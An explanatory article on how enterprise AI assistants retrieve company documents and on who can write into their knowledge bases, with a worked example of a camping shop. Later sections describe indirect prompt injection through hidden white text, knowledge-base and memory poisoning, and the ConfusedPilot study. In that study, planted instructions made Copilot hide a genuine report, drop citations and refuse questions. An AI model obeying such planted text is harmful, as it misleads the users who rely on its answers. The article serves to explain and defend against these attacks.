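# Who can write into an enterprise AI's knowledge base and why that matters

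## How company documents become an AI assistant's answers

An enterprise AI assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Google's Gemini Enterprise, uses a company's files, wiki pages, support tickets and mail to answer employees' questions and sometimes carry out tasks for them. It relies on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. That training did not include the company's internal documents, so the model alone has no information about the company's refund rules or last week's meeting. When someone asks a question, the assistant searches the company's documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

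Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An assistant's knowledge base is all the text it can search, including mail, chat and tickets reached through live connections. Anyone who can add or change that text has write access, whether or not the company meant to grant it, and can affect the answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the method's central security problem, because an attacker does not need to alter the model or the user's question.

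### From a saved file to a cited answer

Suppose a customer service manager at a camping gear shop writes a refund policy of about 6,000 characters and saves it to the team's site on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company files. One sentence of the policy gives customers 30 days to return unused goods for a full refund. The manager doesn't need to do anything else, because Copilot's indexing starts automatically. Administrators can exclude particular sites from indexing, but they can't turn it off. On sites that two or more people can open, new files are added to the index daily.

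Microsoft describes the detailed steps most fully for Azure AI Search, which companies use to build their own assistants. Google Cloud describes much the same sequence for its equivalent.

The software first cuts the document into chunks, the passages it will later search and retrieve. It does this partly because models accept only so much text at a time and a page on many subjects is hard to match to a question about one of them. Microsoft suggests starting with chunks of 512 tokens, with neighbouring chunks sharing a quarter of their length so that an idea that runs across a cut appears whole in at least one of them. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, roughly four characters of English. At about 2,000 characters per chunk, the refund policy is split into four chunks, and the 30-day sentence is in the second. Because the search now works with chunks instead of the whole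 document, it can return the rule without the exceptions for sale items if those are in the fourth chunk.

In the next step, called embedding, a separate model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with related meanings get vectors that lie close together. The index, a searchable copy of the chunks, stores these vectors along with the plain text and usually the title and address of the original file.

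Some days later a clerk asks the assistant, "How long do people have to send a tent back?" The question contains neither "refund" nor "return". The system embeds it with the same model and looks for the chunks whose vectors lie nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a chunk's vector *d*:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The formula has no term for who wrote the chunk or whether it is correct.

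Similarity search handles paraphrase well but is weaker on exact strings such as product codes, so many systems also run a keyword search. Microsoft merges the two lists of results using reciprocal rank fusion. Each chunk scores 1/(*k* + rank) in each list where it appears, with *k* a constant, often 60, and the system adds the scores. A chunk that ranks first in one list and fifth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/65, or about 0.032, which is about twice the score of a chunk that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other.

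A slower, more precise model then reranks the best candidates. Microsoft's *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search* describes a version that takes up to 50 results and scores each from 0 to 4, with 4 for a passage that is highly relevant and answers the question completely. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so a false passage that gave customers 300 days could score as high as the real one, because it would answer the clerk's question just as completely.

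The software places the selected chunks in the prompt along with the clerk's question and the developer's standing instructions, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The model writes that customers have 30 days to return an unused tent, and the assistant attaches a citation that links to the policy. The clerk can open the link and confirm that the sentence is there, but the citation doesn't show whether the sentence is correct.

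In agentic retrieval, a newer design that Microsoft recommends for new systems, a language model plans the search. It splits a complicated question into several narrower ones, runs them at the same time and may try again if the first results are poor. One question can then draw text from several stores without the person asking having chosen them.

### A prepared index or a live connection

Much of a company's text sits outside its shared files, in customer databases, ticket systems and project boards. A connector is software that lets the assistant read from such a system. Microsoft offers over 100 ready-made connectors, for services such as Salesforce, Jira and Zendesk, according to its *Connectors overview*. The two types are synced connectors, which copy content into the index in advance, and federated connectors, which leave content in the source and fetch text when a user asks a question.

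Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* compares copying documents into an index with reading them live. Copying takes more storage and time but can give better search results. By default, Google's synced connectors collect new and changed items every three hours, so the index can lag behind the originals, including after a deletion. A live connection reads the original, so if the shop kept its refund policy in Notion, a note-taking service that Copilot can read live, an edit could appear in the next answer. Microsoft announced the general release of Copilot's live connectors in May 2026 (Bhatia, 2026).

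Microsoft says its search ranks content copied from connected systems on equal terms with a company's own Microsoft 365 files, based on how well it matches the query, how fresh it is and the user's context. The search can therefore rank a support ticket that mentions refund periods against the refund policy itself, and being newer may help the ticket rank higher.

### What the permission check covers

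An assistant that searched everything for everyone would soon show the payroll to the interns. Vendors prevent this with permission-aware retrieval, which means that the assistant retrieves only documents that the person asking is allowed to read. Microsoft documents the mechanism in detail for Azure AI Search, where the built-in form is still a preview feature:

1. While indexing a file, the software also copies the file's access control list, the record of which people and groups may open it. If it cuts the file into chunks, each chunk needs its own copy of that list.
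2. When the clerk asks a question, the assistant sends along a token (here a digital pass, unrelated to the tokens of text) that identifies the clerk and the clerk's groups.
3. The search service compares that identity with the list stored beside each result and returns only the results that match.

With a live connector, the source system checks the clerk's access. The clerk signs in with personal credentials, and Copilot then reaches only what the clerk could already see there, according to Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview*. Similarly, Google's connectors import access lists along with the data from systems such as SharePoint, Jira and ServiceNow, as Google Cloud's *Architecting Gemini Enterprise for Regulated Industries* explains.

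All of these checks concern who can read a document. The sample access list in Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources* has a field for "readers", which holds users and groups, but no field for writers. Microsoft says Copilot requires users to have "at least view permissions". Sensitivity labels, which some companies add, grade how secret a document is, so a public web page full of errors would carry the same label as an accurate one.

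The read check is the right test for keeping secrets. For the refund policy, it establishes only that the clerk may open the file. An abandoned draft in the same folder also passes, as does any message in the clerk's inbox, whoever sent it. SharePoint does control who can save to a folder, and a company that lets only two managers edit its policies has good reason to trust what it finds there. But the read check ignores who can edit a file, so text from that folder arrives in the prompt beside text from places where many more people can write, from administrators to strangers with an email address.

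### False facts and hidden instructions

A poisoned document is one that someone plants or alters to change an assistant's behaviour. It can do harm in two ways.

A document in the knowledge base can contain a false fact. Suppose a prankster changes "30 days" to "300 days" in the refund policy. The search finds the right chunk, the model summarises it faithfully, and the citation leads to the real file. Every component works as designed, but the clerk gives a customer the wrong answer. An honest typing error would have the same effect, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether the change was deliberate.

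It can also contain an instruction. Suppose the prankster leaves the 30 days alone but adds white text on a white background at the foot of the page, asking any AI system that processes the page to end its reply with a short poem about tents. A person reading the policy won't see the added text, but the software extracts text regardless of colour, so the clerk may get a correct answer followed by a poem. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in retrieved content as if its user had given them. It is indirect because the writer leaves text where the assistant will find it and never uses the assistant. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening software to approve it.

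False facts and hidden instructions need different remedies. A filter that looks for commands won't catch a false refund period of "300 days". A colleague who knows the policy would spot that error at once but miss an instruction written in white text. The false refund period affects answers about refunds, but an instruction can concern anything the assistant is able to do once the chunk is in the prompt.

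Neither one alters the model. Microsoft says that Azure AI Search supplies inputs to the prompt "but doesn't train the model", and also that it does not train Copilot's underlying models on the company data that Copilot reads. Training-data poisoning, in which someone plants text in the material a model learns from, does alter the model. Training on that text makes small adjustments across the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Deleting the text afterwards doesn't undo those adjustments, so the developer has to retrain the model or correct it with further training. At the camping shop, once someone restores the sentence or deletes the white line and the index updates, the next answer is right. Removing text fully fixes the problem only if the company knows which text to remove and removes every copy. A company that also trains a model on its own documents faces both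 problems.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Engineers have dealt with systems that mix data and commands before. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how the American telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Starting in the 1980s, a system called SS7 prevented this by sending the commands over a separate channel.

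Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. That problem also has a structural remedy, the parameterised query. The programmer sets the command in advance and leaves a marked slot for the visitor's text. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then cannot interpret anything in the slot as an instruction.

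A language model has no such slot, because the developer's instructions, the retrieved chunks and the clerk's question reach it as one sequence of tokens. It calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence, appends it and repeats. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put markers around retrieved text, train the model to prioritise its instructions over anything in the data, or scan for suspicious passages. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes all three as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not inherently make one. These measures can make a model less likely to obey the white text, but they do not give the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

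Ordinary documents make the line even harder to draw. A refund policy is full of commands, such as "ask for the receipt before you issue a refund", and the clerk wants the assistant to take them into account. A model that ignored every command in its retrieved text would be little help with policy questions.

### The confused deputy

The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its wide powers for someone who lacks them. In the textbook case, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the system's billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrites the accounts because it has no way to detect that it is acting for someone who isn't allowed to write there.

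An assistant is in a similar position, because it works with the clerk's permissions on text that other people wrote. How much this matters depends on what else the assistant can do. Microsoft says Copilot's chat cannot write to outside systems by default, but companies can extend it and can build agents that create tickets, update sales records or reset passwords. The Record reports that, according to NCSC guidance, the traditional fixes for a confused deputy do not work for language models. Those fixes depend on identifying whose request the program is carrying out, and in a prompt the clerk's request and a customer's ticket are parts of the same text.

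Permission-aware retrieval does not help here. Suppose the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, and a line in a customer's ticket leads it to issue one the clerk never asked for. The clerk is allowed to read the ticket and issue the refund, so every permission check passes.

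## Who can write to the sources an assistant reads

The read check doesn't cover who can write to a source, so a company that wants to know whose text can reach its assistant has to go through the sources one at a time. Few security teams seem to do this. In *RAG security*, the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) describes teams that spend hours checking what users type into an assistant and then accept the documents unchecked because "that's all internal data". Much of that data comes from outside the company, and much of the rest comes from employees who don't know they are supplying an AI system.

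The table lists the main classes of writer. The entries describe common arrangements, and any one company's may be stricter.

| Writer | Channel | How the company identifies the writer | Who reviews the text first | Whose questions can retrieve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index administrators | Settings that connect a source; direct loading into the index | Work account with an administrator role | Usually nobody | Everyone who uses the assistant |
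| Employees | Shared files, wiki pages, chat | Work account | Usually nobody | Colleagues with read access |
| Contractors and guests | Files and sites that staff share with them | Guest account, or nothing if a link needs no sign-in | Usually nobody | Staff who can read the same files |
| Vendors | Imported manuals and help pages | The vendor's name, seldom the individual author's | The vendor's own editors | Staff who use the product |
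| Customers | Tickets, forms, reviews | Customer account, or a name typed into a box | Usually nobody before the text is stored | Mostly support and sales staff |
| External senders | Mail, invitations, shared files | Sender's address | Spam and malware filters, which don't check facts | The recipient, or a team with a shared mailbox |
| Authors of public web pages | Web search | The site's address | Nobody at the company | Anyone whose assistant searches the web |
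| Assistants | Summaries, drafts, stored notes | The account of the user or of the software | The user, if the user reads the draft | Whoever can read the saved text |

Administrators are the smallest group of writers and have the widest reach. On SharePoint, a site administrator has full control of the site and can appoint other administrators. Whoever manages the assistant's connectors can add a new group of writers in an afternoon by connecting another source, such as the ticket system.

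Members of SharePoint's Approvers group can approve pages and documents, but Microsoft doesn't include that group in the standard team site, which comes with Owners, Members and Visitors. Unless someone sets up an approval step, a file that a member saves there goes into the index without anyone else having read it.

Write access can extend to the assistant itself. Every SharePoint site now includes an agent, a small assistant that answers from that site's content, and site owners can create more. According to Orchestry, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, any site member can edit these agents, even ones the site owner has approved.

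In a custom-built assistant, the index may not record who wrote each entry. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, points out that FAISS, a widely used software library for searching vectors, does not track who owns a document or control who may add one. The software around the library has to do both.

### Defaults that let people write

A department usually keeps its files on a team site, which the owner can make private or public, meaning open to the whole company. Microsoft gives the group "Everyone except external users" the Edit permission on a public team site, and administrators can't change that default. Every user the company adds joins the group automatically. An owner who makes a site public so that colleagues can look up the refund policy therefore also lets all of them rewrite it.

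*Default Sharepoint Permissions Set to Everyone for Public Communities* (J_W, 2024), a post on Microsoft's user forum, reported that each new public community came with a SharePoint site that included everyone in the company as a member. A reply confirmed that public workspaces in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, behave the same way. The only remedy it offered was to change the document library's permissions.

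Sharing links also grant write access, but less visibly. By default, Microsoft sets a company's limit on external sharing to "Anyone", the most open of four levels, though an administrator can lower it. Whoever has an "Anyone" link can use it without signing in. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for sharing files and folders with unauthenticated users*, such a link lets people edit a file by default, and a link to a folder also lets them upload new files. When a company permits "Anyone" links, the sharing window normally offers that type first.

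Suppose the camping shop never changed these settings, and the site that holds the refund policy permits "Anyone" links. A packaging supplier wants to know how returns work, so the manager clicks "Share", copies the link and sends it, meaning only to let the supplier read the page. The supplier forwards it to a colleague. Either of them can now change "30 days" to "300 days" in the shop's own copy of the policy, and the clerk's assistant will use the new figure once the index updates. Microsoft says access through these links can't be audited, so the shop may never learn who made the change.

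Individual sites can have stricter settings than the company. Where a site requires guests to sign in, the sharing window offers a link for "Only people in your organization" instead. That keeps strangers out but may still let any colleague with the link edit the file. Maester is an automated tool for testing Microsoft 365 settings. Its documentation for one check, *Ensure the SharePoint default sharing link permission is set*, gives "Edit" as the default permission for new links. It recommends "View", following a benchmark from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security standards.

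Links also affect whose assistant can find a file. Creating a link doesn't make a file searchable for the whole company, because a person normally has to open the link first. But if an employee uses Outlook or a Teams chat to send a link that works only inside the organisation, Microsoft treats it as opened for each individual recipient, up to 100. A link for "Specific people" makes the file available through Copilot to everyone it names, including the members of any security group. An employee can therefore write a document and put it within reach of many colleagues' assistants without those colleagues opening it.

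These rules about opening links don't limit the damage in the supplier's case. The clerks could already read the refund policy as members of the site, so they get the altered text even if they never see the link.

Guest accounts are easier to trace, because guests have to sign in. But by default, Microsoft lets every user in an organisation, including guests, invite outside people as guests, so the number of guests can grow without an administrator's involvement. An invitation doesn't by itself give access to any particular folder. If a company turns external sharing off and later turns it on again, guests who previously had access to a site regain it.

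Public intake forms deliberately accept text from strangers, even if nobody had an AI assistant in mind. Microsoft's *Create a file request* describes one such channel. An employee chooses a folder and sends out a link, and anyone with the link can upload files to that folder but can't see, edit or delete anything in it. Uploaders who aren't signed in type a first and last name, and the system adds a prefix to the file so that the employee can tell who sent it. Microsoft doesn't validate the name, so a stranger can upload a file under the manager's name. The employee gets an email about each upload and may well look at the file, but the upload is complete by then.

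Email works much the same way, except that no one has to create a link. Anyone who knows an address can write to it, and an assistant that searches the inbox may retrieve any message the filters don't stop. Older search tools also found unwanted messages, but they showed the message with its sender's name and left the employee to read it.

Some institutions have tightened their sharing settings. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville's *OneDrive and SharePoint Online Link Sharing* announced that the default link permission would change from "Edit" to "View" and that the default link type would become "Specific people". The University of Florida's *Default Sharing Options for M365* told staff that existing "Anyone" links would stop working in February 2025. Users at Tennessee can still choose "Edit" when they share with specific people, so the new default does more to prevent accidental sharing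 than deliberate sharing.

### What companies have measured

Bhatia lists public sites, broad default links and the "everyone except external users" group among the causes of oversharing, the industry's word for files that too many people can read. The same settings determine who can edit files, but the published surveys focus on who can read them. These surveys come mostly from firms that sell tools for finding exposed files, and the firms count secrets at risk of leaking.

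The closest figure on editing dates from 2020, when *Leaky O365 Links*, by the security company Netskope, reported that 8% of Office 365 business users on Netskope's platform had shared documents by "Anyone" link. It also noted that links for a whole organisation allowed editing by default. Netskope did not report how many of the links allowed editing, so the 8% shows how common the risky kind of link was but not how many outsiders could edit documents.

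The figures on reading are much larger and more recent:

- Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) covered a sample of the vendor's customers in the first half of 2025. On average, each had shared more than 3 million sensitive records with outside domains and more than 2 million without restrictions.
- Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) examined 1,000 organisations and found exposed sensitive cloud data at 90% of them. CPABC's *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI’s Impact on Data Security*, from the professional body for accountants in British Columbia, adds from Varonis that more than 87% had sensitive data exposed to every user.
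- Infosecurity Magazine reported on a 2023 scan of about 6.5 million Google Drive files by the security firm Metomic, which found that companies had shared 34.2% of them with outside contacts.

None of these is a count of editors. A payroll file that every employee can open is a leak, but its contents may be reliable if only two people can change it. A page with nothing secret on it, such as the refund policy, won't appear in a survey of sensitive records even if a thousand people can edit it.

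Other surveys count people or permissions without showing what the permissions allow. BetterCloud's *Unlocking a Safer SaaS Stack*, based partly on the software vendor's own data from May 2025, found that at the average company using Google Workspace, a quarter of files had between 5 and 35 sharing permissions and half had one or none. VentureBeat reported in 2021 that companies had between 1,000 and 15,000 external collaborators, based on data from the security firm DoControl. Varonis counted an average of 176,000 inactive external identities per organisation, according to CPABC. An inactive account may still have edit rights that its owner has forgotten and that a thief could use, but nobody has published how many do.

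A company can get better numbers about itself. Microsoft says the administrator of a SharePoint site can export a spreadsheet of every file, user, permission and link on the site. According to a guide from Illinois State University, the spreadsheet separates "Read" from "Contribute", which includes editing, and members of the organisation from guests. Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users* announced another report, for August 2026, that lists each item staff have shared with the "Everyone" groups.

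Even a careful count from the spreadsheet will be too low wherever staff use sharing links, because the report lists a link under the user name "SharingLink" and can't identify people who received a forwarded "Anyone" link.

### The writer set

Edit rights on files are only part of the count, because a stranger who can't edit anything can still send a ticket. It helps to define one quantity that covers both. For a user *u*, the writer set *W*(*u*) is everyone whose text could reach the prompt when *u* asks a question:

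*W*(*u*) = ⋃ (*E*ₛ ∪ *A*ₛ), taken over every source *s* in *S*(*u*)

Here *S*(*u*) is the set of sources the assistant may retrieve from for *u*. It has to include every such source because, with agentic retrieval, the clerk doesn't choose among them. *E*ₛ is the set of people who can change existing items in source *s*, and *A*ₛ is the set of people who can add new items there. The symbol ⋃ merges the sets, so each person counts once, however many sources they can write to.

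Suppose the camping shop is now a chain with 1,000 staff. It connects four sources to the clerk's assistant, one after another.

The first source is a wiki that 12 employees can edit, and the support manager probably knows them all by name.

The second source is a shared drive that all 1,000 staff and 80 guests can edit. The 12 wiki editors are already among the staff, so connecting the drive raises the number of people who can write to the assistant's sources from 12 to 1,080, which is 90 times as many.

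The third is the public ticket form. Anyone who finds it can write, so from here on the number of possible writers has no upper limit. The shop can still count the people who have used the form. If 25,000 different customer addresses sent tickets last year, and none belongs to a member of staff or a guest, there are 26,080 known writers.

The last source is the clerk's own mailbox. Last year 600 outside addresses wrote to the clerk, 450 of which had also sent tickets. The other 150 bring the number of known writers to 26,230.

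| Sources connected | Who can write | Staff, guests and outside addresses known to have written |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 12 employees | 12 |
| Wiki and drive | Staff and guests | 1,080 |
| Wiki, drive and ticket form | Anyone | 26,080 |
| All four | Anyone | 26,230 |
| All except the ticket form | Anyone with the clerk's address | 1,680 |
| All except the mailbox | Anyone | 26,080 |
| All except the drive | Anyone | 26,230 |
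| Wiki and drive only, after removing both open channels | Staff and guests | 1,080 |

Disconnecting a source removes only the people who couldn't write to any other source. If the shop disconnects the ticket form, the number of known writers falls by more than 90%, but a stranger can still email the clerk. The number of possible writers has an upper limit again only if the shop disconnects both the form and the mailbox. Disconnecting the drive removes nobody, because the staff and guests can all email the clerk.

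Dropping the drive would still help, because staff and guests could no longer alter a file that a thousand people's assistants use. Most of them would be left with messages that reach one clerk. It is therefore also useful to count the users each writer can reach. The reach of a writer *w* is the set of users whose writer set includes *w*. A wiki editor reaches all 1,000 staff if all of them can read the wiki. If 40 people work in support, someone who files a ticket reaches those 40. A stranger who knows only the clerk's address reaches the clerk.

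The writer set also differs between colleagues, even on the same day, and a single figure for "the company's AI" would hide this. If a warehouse worker's assistant searches the wiki and the drive but not tickets or mail, the set for that worker's questions contains 1,080 writers.

The numbers are right only if the permissions are what the administrator thinks they are. A forwarded "Anyone" link to one file on the drive, with the default edit rights, adds an unknown number of people to the 1,080. The formula also doesn't account for copying. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into the wiki, the formula counts the employee but not the supplier, whose sentences still reach the prompt.

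An answer may depend on the honesty and account security of everyone who can write to the assistant's sources. A large number of such people does not mean that an attack is likely, since nearly all of the 25,000 customers just want a tent pole replaced.

### Why researchers assume insert-only access

Most researchers who test poisoned documents assume that the attacker has insert-only access and can add documents to the knowledge base but can't read or delete what is already there. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes this assumption as realistic. Its example is a knowledge base built from public sites such as Wikipedia and LinkedIn, where an attacker can add text to the pages.

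In the formula above, insert-only attackers belong to *A*ₛ but not to *E*ₛ. Most outsiders are in this position. Someone who sends an email can't see the rest of the inbox, and someone who fills in a ticket form can't delete the refund policy. Microsoft's description of its file request feature matches the definition almost word for word.

The assumption also makes a successful attack more informative, because if adding one document is enough to change an answer, anyone with greater powers can change it too. Researchers therefore often limit the attacker further. *DenialRAG* (2026) allows the attacker a single document of at most 100 words and no test questions to the system. *EmoRAG* (2025) keeps the planted text below 0.01% of the knowledge base, or fewer than 20 items in a collection of 200,000, though its attacker may also submit questions.

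Studies that seem to assume the same attacker differ in whether that attacker can ask the assistant questions. The attacker in *RIPRAG* (2025) can insert documents and chat with the system, and so can learn from its replies. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) also lets its attacker ask questions and see the final answers. An employee could do both, as could a customer of a shop with a public chatbot. A stranger who can only send mail to the clerk could not, so the results of these studies apply less directly to that case.

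An attacker can sometimes write to an assistant's sources without inserting a document. Some agents keep notes from one session and read them in later ones. Tran and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker plants false records in an agent's memory just by asking it questions, because the agent saves the records itself. If users share that memory, everyone allowed to ask the agent questions should be counted among the people who can write to it.

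How well the assumption fits a company is less certain. *EmoRAG* supports it with an earlier estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and with public code repositories that anyone can contribute to. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* points to third-party data feeds and collaborative wikis. *TriShieldRAG* argues that anyone who can edit a shared wiki fits the assumption, with "no insider access required". Editing Wikipedia requires no insider access, but the people who can edit a company's wiki are mostly its employees. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) says that many retrieval systems use a fixed collection with known sources and limited write access, unlike agents that read what strangers post on the web.

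*ToxicRAG* (2026) is unusually direct about this. Its attacker can add one document for each target question, and whether a real deployment would grant that access is "outside the scope of the evaluation". *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (2026) likewise begins at the point where the planted documents are already searchable and the user may read them. The success rates in such studies are therefore conditional. Written out, the chance that an attack works is

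P(success) = P(text gets in) × P(success | text gets in)

where "gets in" means that the text is in the index and the person asking has permission to read it. The experiments measure the second factor. The first depends on the company, and it varies enormously between sources. For the camping chain's ticket form it is close to 1, at least for questions from the support team. For the wiki it depends on whether one of 12 employees acts in bad faith or loses control of an account. An attack that succeeds in 90% of trials once the text is in place would succeed about 90% of the time through the form, but only 0.9% of the time through a channel that lets the text in once in a hundred attempts.

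The assumption understates what an attacker with employee edit rights can do. A customer's ticket that mentions a 300-day refund period has to compete with the real policy in the search results, and the model may see both. An employee can change the policy itself, and once the index updates, the assistant may have no correct version to find.

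## The view that this is an ordinary insider problem

On one view, a poisoned document is an ordinary case of insider threat, the security term for harm done by people an organisation has trusted with access. An employee who changes "30 days" to "300 days" in the refund policy needs an account with edit rights. The company knows whose account it is, can log its activity, and can warn or dismiss its owner. If this view is right, the controls companies already apply to their staff would be enough.

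Two more arguments support this view. First, an assistant cites its sources, so a reader who doubts an answer can open the file and see who wrote it. Second, colleagues with edit rights could mislead people long before AI assistants existed, for example by putting a false figure in a shared spreadsheet and waiting for a manager to rely on it. Companies coped by giving edit rights to people they trusted and asking questions when two documents disagreed.

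Even the researchers behind the best-known attack of this kind partly agree. The *ConfusedPilot* website, run by SPARK Lab at the University of Texas at Austin, describes the attack as "a data security problem" for companies with insider threats. The lab mainly blames badly configured access controls, and says it saw the same problem in assistants other than Microsoft's. Much of its advice, such as segmenting and auditing data and tagging staff who pose a risk, would suit any insider-risk programme. It also warns that a perfect hierarchy of access is very hard to build.

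### Three employees and two sales reports

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack in a hypothetical firm whose employees share files and use what was then called Copilot for Microsoft 365. The researchers worked at a university and at Symmetry Systems, a data security company.

Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a report on winter sales of fleece jackets that shows revenue rising in three areas and proposes expanding into a fourth. Bob, the executive who makes such decisions, asks Copilot about jacket sales and gets Alice's figures with a link to her report. Eve, a saleswoman who works under Alice, wants the company to pull out of the region. The researchers allow her only to save a document of her own where Bob's assistant can read it. She can't alter Bob's question or break into any system.

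Eve's first attempt fails. Her report has a similar title to Alice's but shows much lower revenue, falling in all three areas, and announces that the company is closing its operations there. Copilot tells Bob about both reports and links to both. The researchers assume that Bob would become suspicious and that Eve's report would come under scrutiny, as one would expect on the insider view. But in the answer they print, the two links are swapped, and Eve's falling percentages appear beside Alice's revenue figures. The researchers don't comment on either error, so it isn't clear whether they or Copilot made them.

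In the next attempts, Eve's report also contains instructions to the assistant. Copilot then omits Alice's report and tells Bob that sales are falling, citing only Eve's report, although Alice's file is unchanged and Bob can still open it. The instructions work whether they are at the beginning, middle or end of the document.

Further instructions made Copilot omit the citation as well, so Bob could only trust the answer or discard it. Others made Copilot refuse to discuss the subject at all on grounds of security policy, which also kept it from using Alice's genuine report. Finally, after Eve deleted a false report, Copilot kept using it for a while, with a link that led to an error page. RoyChowdhury and colleagues conclude that Bob couldn't identify the culprit from a dead link. An administrator might be able to do so from the system's records of file activity, but the researchers tested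 only what Bob would see.

These results weaken the comparison with the spreadsheet. A dishonest colleague could always add a false report to a folder, but needed permission to move or delete the true one to hide it from Bob. Eve achieved the same effect without that permission because Copilot, which could read both reports for Bob, followed her instructions about which one to use. Denying her permission to edit Alice's files would not have prevented this.

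The citation argument also becomes weaker, though it doesn't fail entirely. A careful reader has reason to distrust an answer without a source, but a citation doesn't help when someone has altered the official file.

### How long the attack took to work

RoyChowdhury and colleagues filled a SharePoint drive with documents generated from HotpotQA, a public set of questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia. They included 100 to 500 genuine documents on the target topic and added false ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. Then they asked Copilot the same question repeatedly and noted when the answer changed.

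| Effect of the false documents | 1 false, 100 genuine | 50 false, 500 genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents disappear from the answer | 74 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Citation disappears | 213 seconds | 687 seconds |
| Copilot refuses the question | 284 seconds | 712 seconds |
| Citation disappears, once the first effect is in place | 38 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Copilot refuses, once the first effect is in place | 57 seconds | 138 seconds |

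Even the slowest attack took effect in under 12 minutes. Having 100 genuine documents for every false one only delayed the result, and the researchers attributed the delay to the extra time Copilot needed to index and retrieve them. Restricting what an employee could read also slowed the attack but didn't stop it. When the attacker could open only half of the 500 genuine documents, five false ones took 587 seconds to displace them, up from 336 seconds.

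The researchers report these delays but not how often an attack failed, so the figures can't be read as success rates. The figures also come from a drive that held only documents made for the test.

Deleted text lasted less time than the alarm about it suggests. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* reported that corrupted information may linger after someone removes the document. In the tests, it lingered for about 42 seconds after a false document was deleted, and for about 74 seconds when the attacker removed only the false passage from the file. Genuine documents took longer to disappear, at 164 and 183 seconds. The same lag can expose a confidential file that someone shares by mistake and quickly withdraws.

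The deleted text remained available because the index had not been updated since the deletion. Updating the index at every change would prevent this, but answers would take longer and use more computing power. Google's connectors update on a three-hour schedule, so a deleted refund policy could continue to affect answers for about three hours.

Copilot has changed since 2024, but it is hard to tell whether Eve's report would still work. Microsoft says it has given Copilot defences against prompt injection and keeps adding more, and that some reported behaviours no longer occur. It doesn't appear to have published a response to ConfusedPilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of more recent attacks on Copilot, supports the claim that Microsoft fixes particular weaknesses. The researcher retried an old trick for extracting Copilot's standing instructions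 and found that Microsoft had blocked it.

The same researcher notes that most defences concentrate on the channels an assistant could use to send data out. Those defences would do little against Eve, because her report only has to show Bob the wrong sales figures and doesn't send any data out.

### Malice, stolen accounts and honest mistakes

Eve is only one kind of insider. A false document can also come from a thief using an employee's account, or from an employee who makes a mistake. The insider view works best for Eve, because the threat of dismissal can't deter the thief or prevent an honest mistake.

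Stolen accounts weaken the argument that logs will identify the culprit. If someone steals the support manager's password and changes the refund policy, the change is logged under the manager's name. The company may start by questioning the wrong person, and the thief may be in another country. Trickery can cause similar confusion without a theft. A Cloud Security Alliance article on ConfusedPilot notes that a malicious document could enter a knowledge base through social engineering, which means manipulating an honest person into doing what the attacker wants. An employee who saves a forged supplier notice to the shared drive, for example, has used a genuine account in good faith.

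Mistakes can happen without an attacker. Suppose the camping shop rejected a 60-day refund period last spring but left the draft in the policy folder. The author was allowed to save it there, and the clerk is allowed to read it. If the draft is newer than the official policy, the search may rank it higher. Stephen Kowski of the security firm SlashNext told Infosecurity Magazine that decisions based on "inaccurate, draft or incomplete data" are among the biggest risks for business leaders.

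A stale draft resembles Eve's first attempt because both contain false information but no instructions. If the search returns both the draft and the official policy, the clerk has a fair chance of noticing the conflict. If the draft matches the question better and the official policy isn't among the selected chunks, the clerk sees only the draft's figure of 60 days.

The best figures on how often each kind of insider causes harm come from surveys of security incidents, but they fit this subject only loosely. Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, found people inside the organisation behind 12% of breaches, down from 18% a year earlier. Errors caused 1,750 breaches and deliberate misuse of access caused 766. The motive in 60% of the misuse cases was convenience, as when someone emails company files to a private account to work on them at home. Money was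 the motive in 33% and a grudge in 4%.

Errors have remained a more common factor in breaches than misuse, though both shares have fallen. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), errors fell from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 8% in 2026, and misuse fell from 8% to 3%. Verizon attributes part of the decline in misuse to changes in which organisations supply its data and how well they detect malicious insiders.

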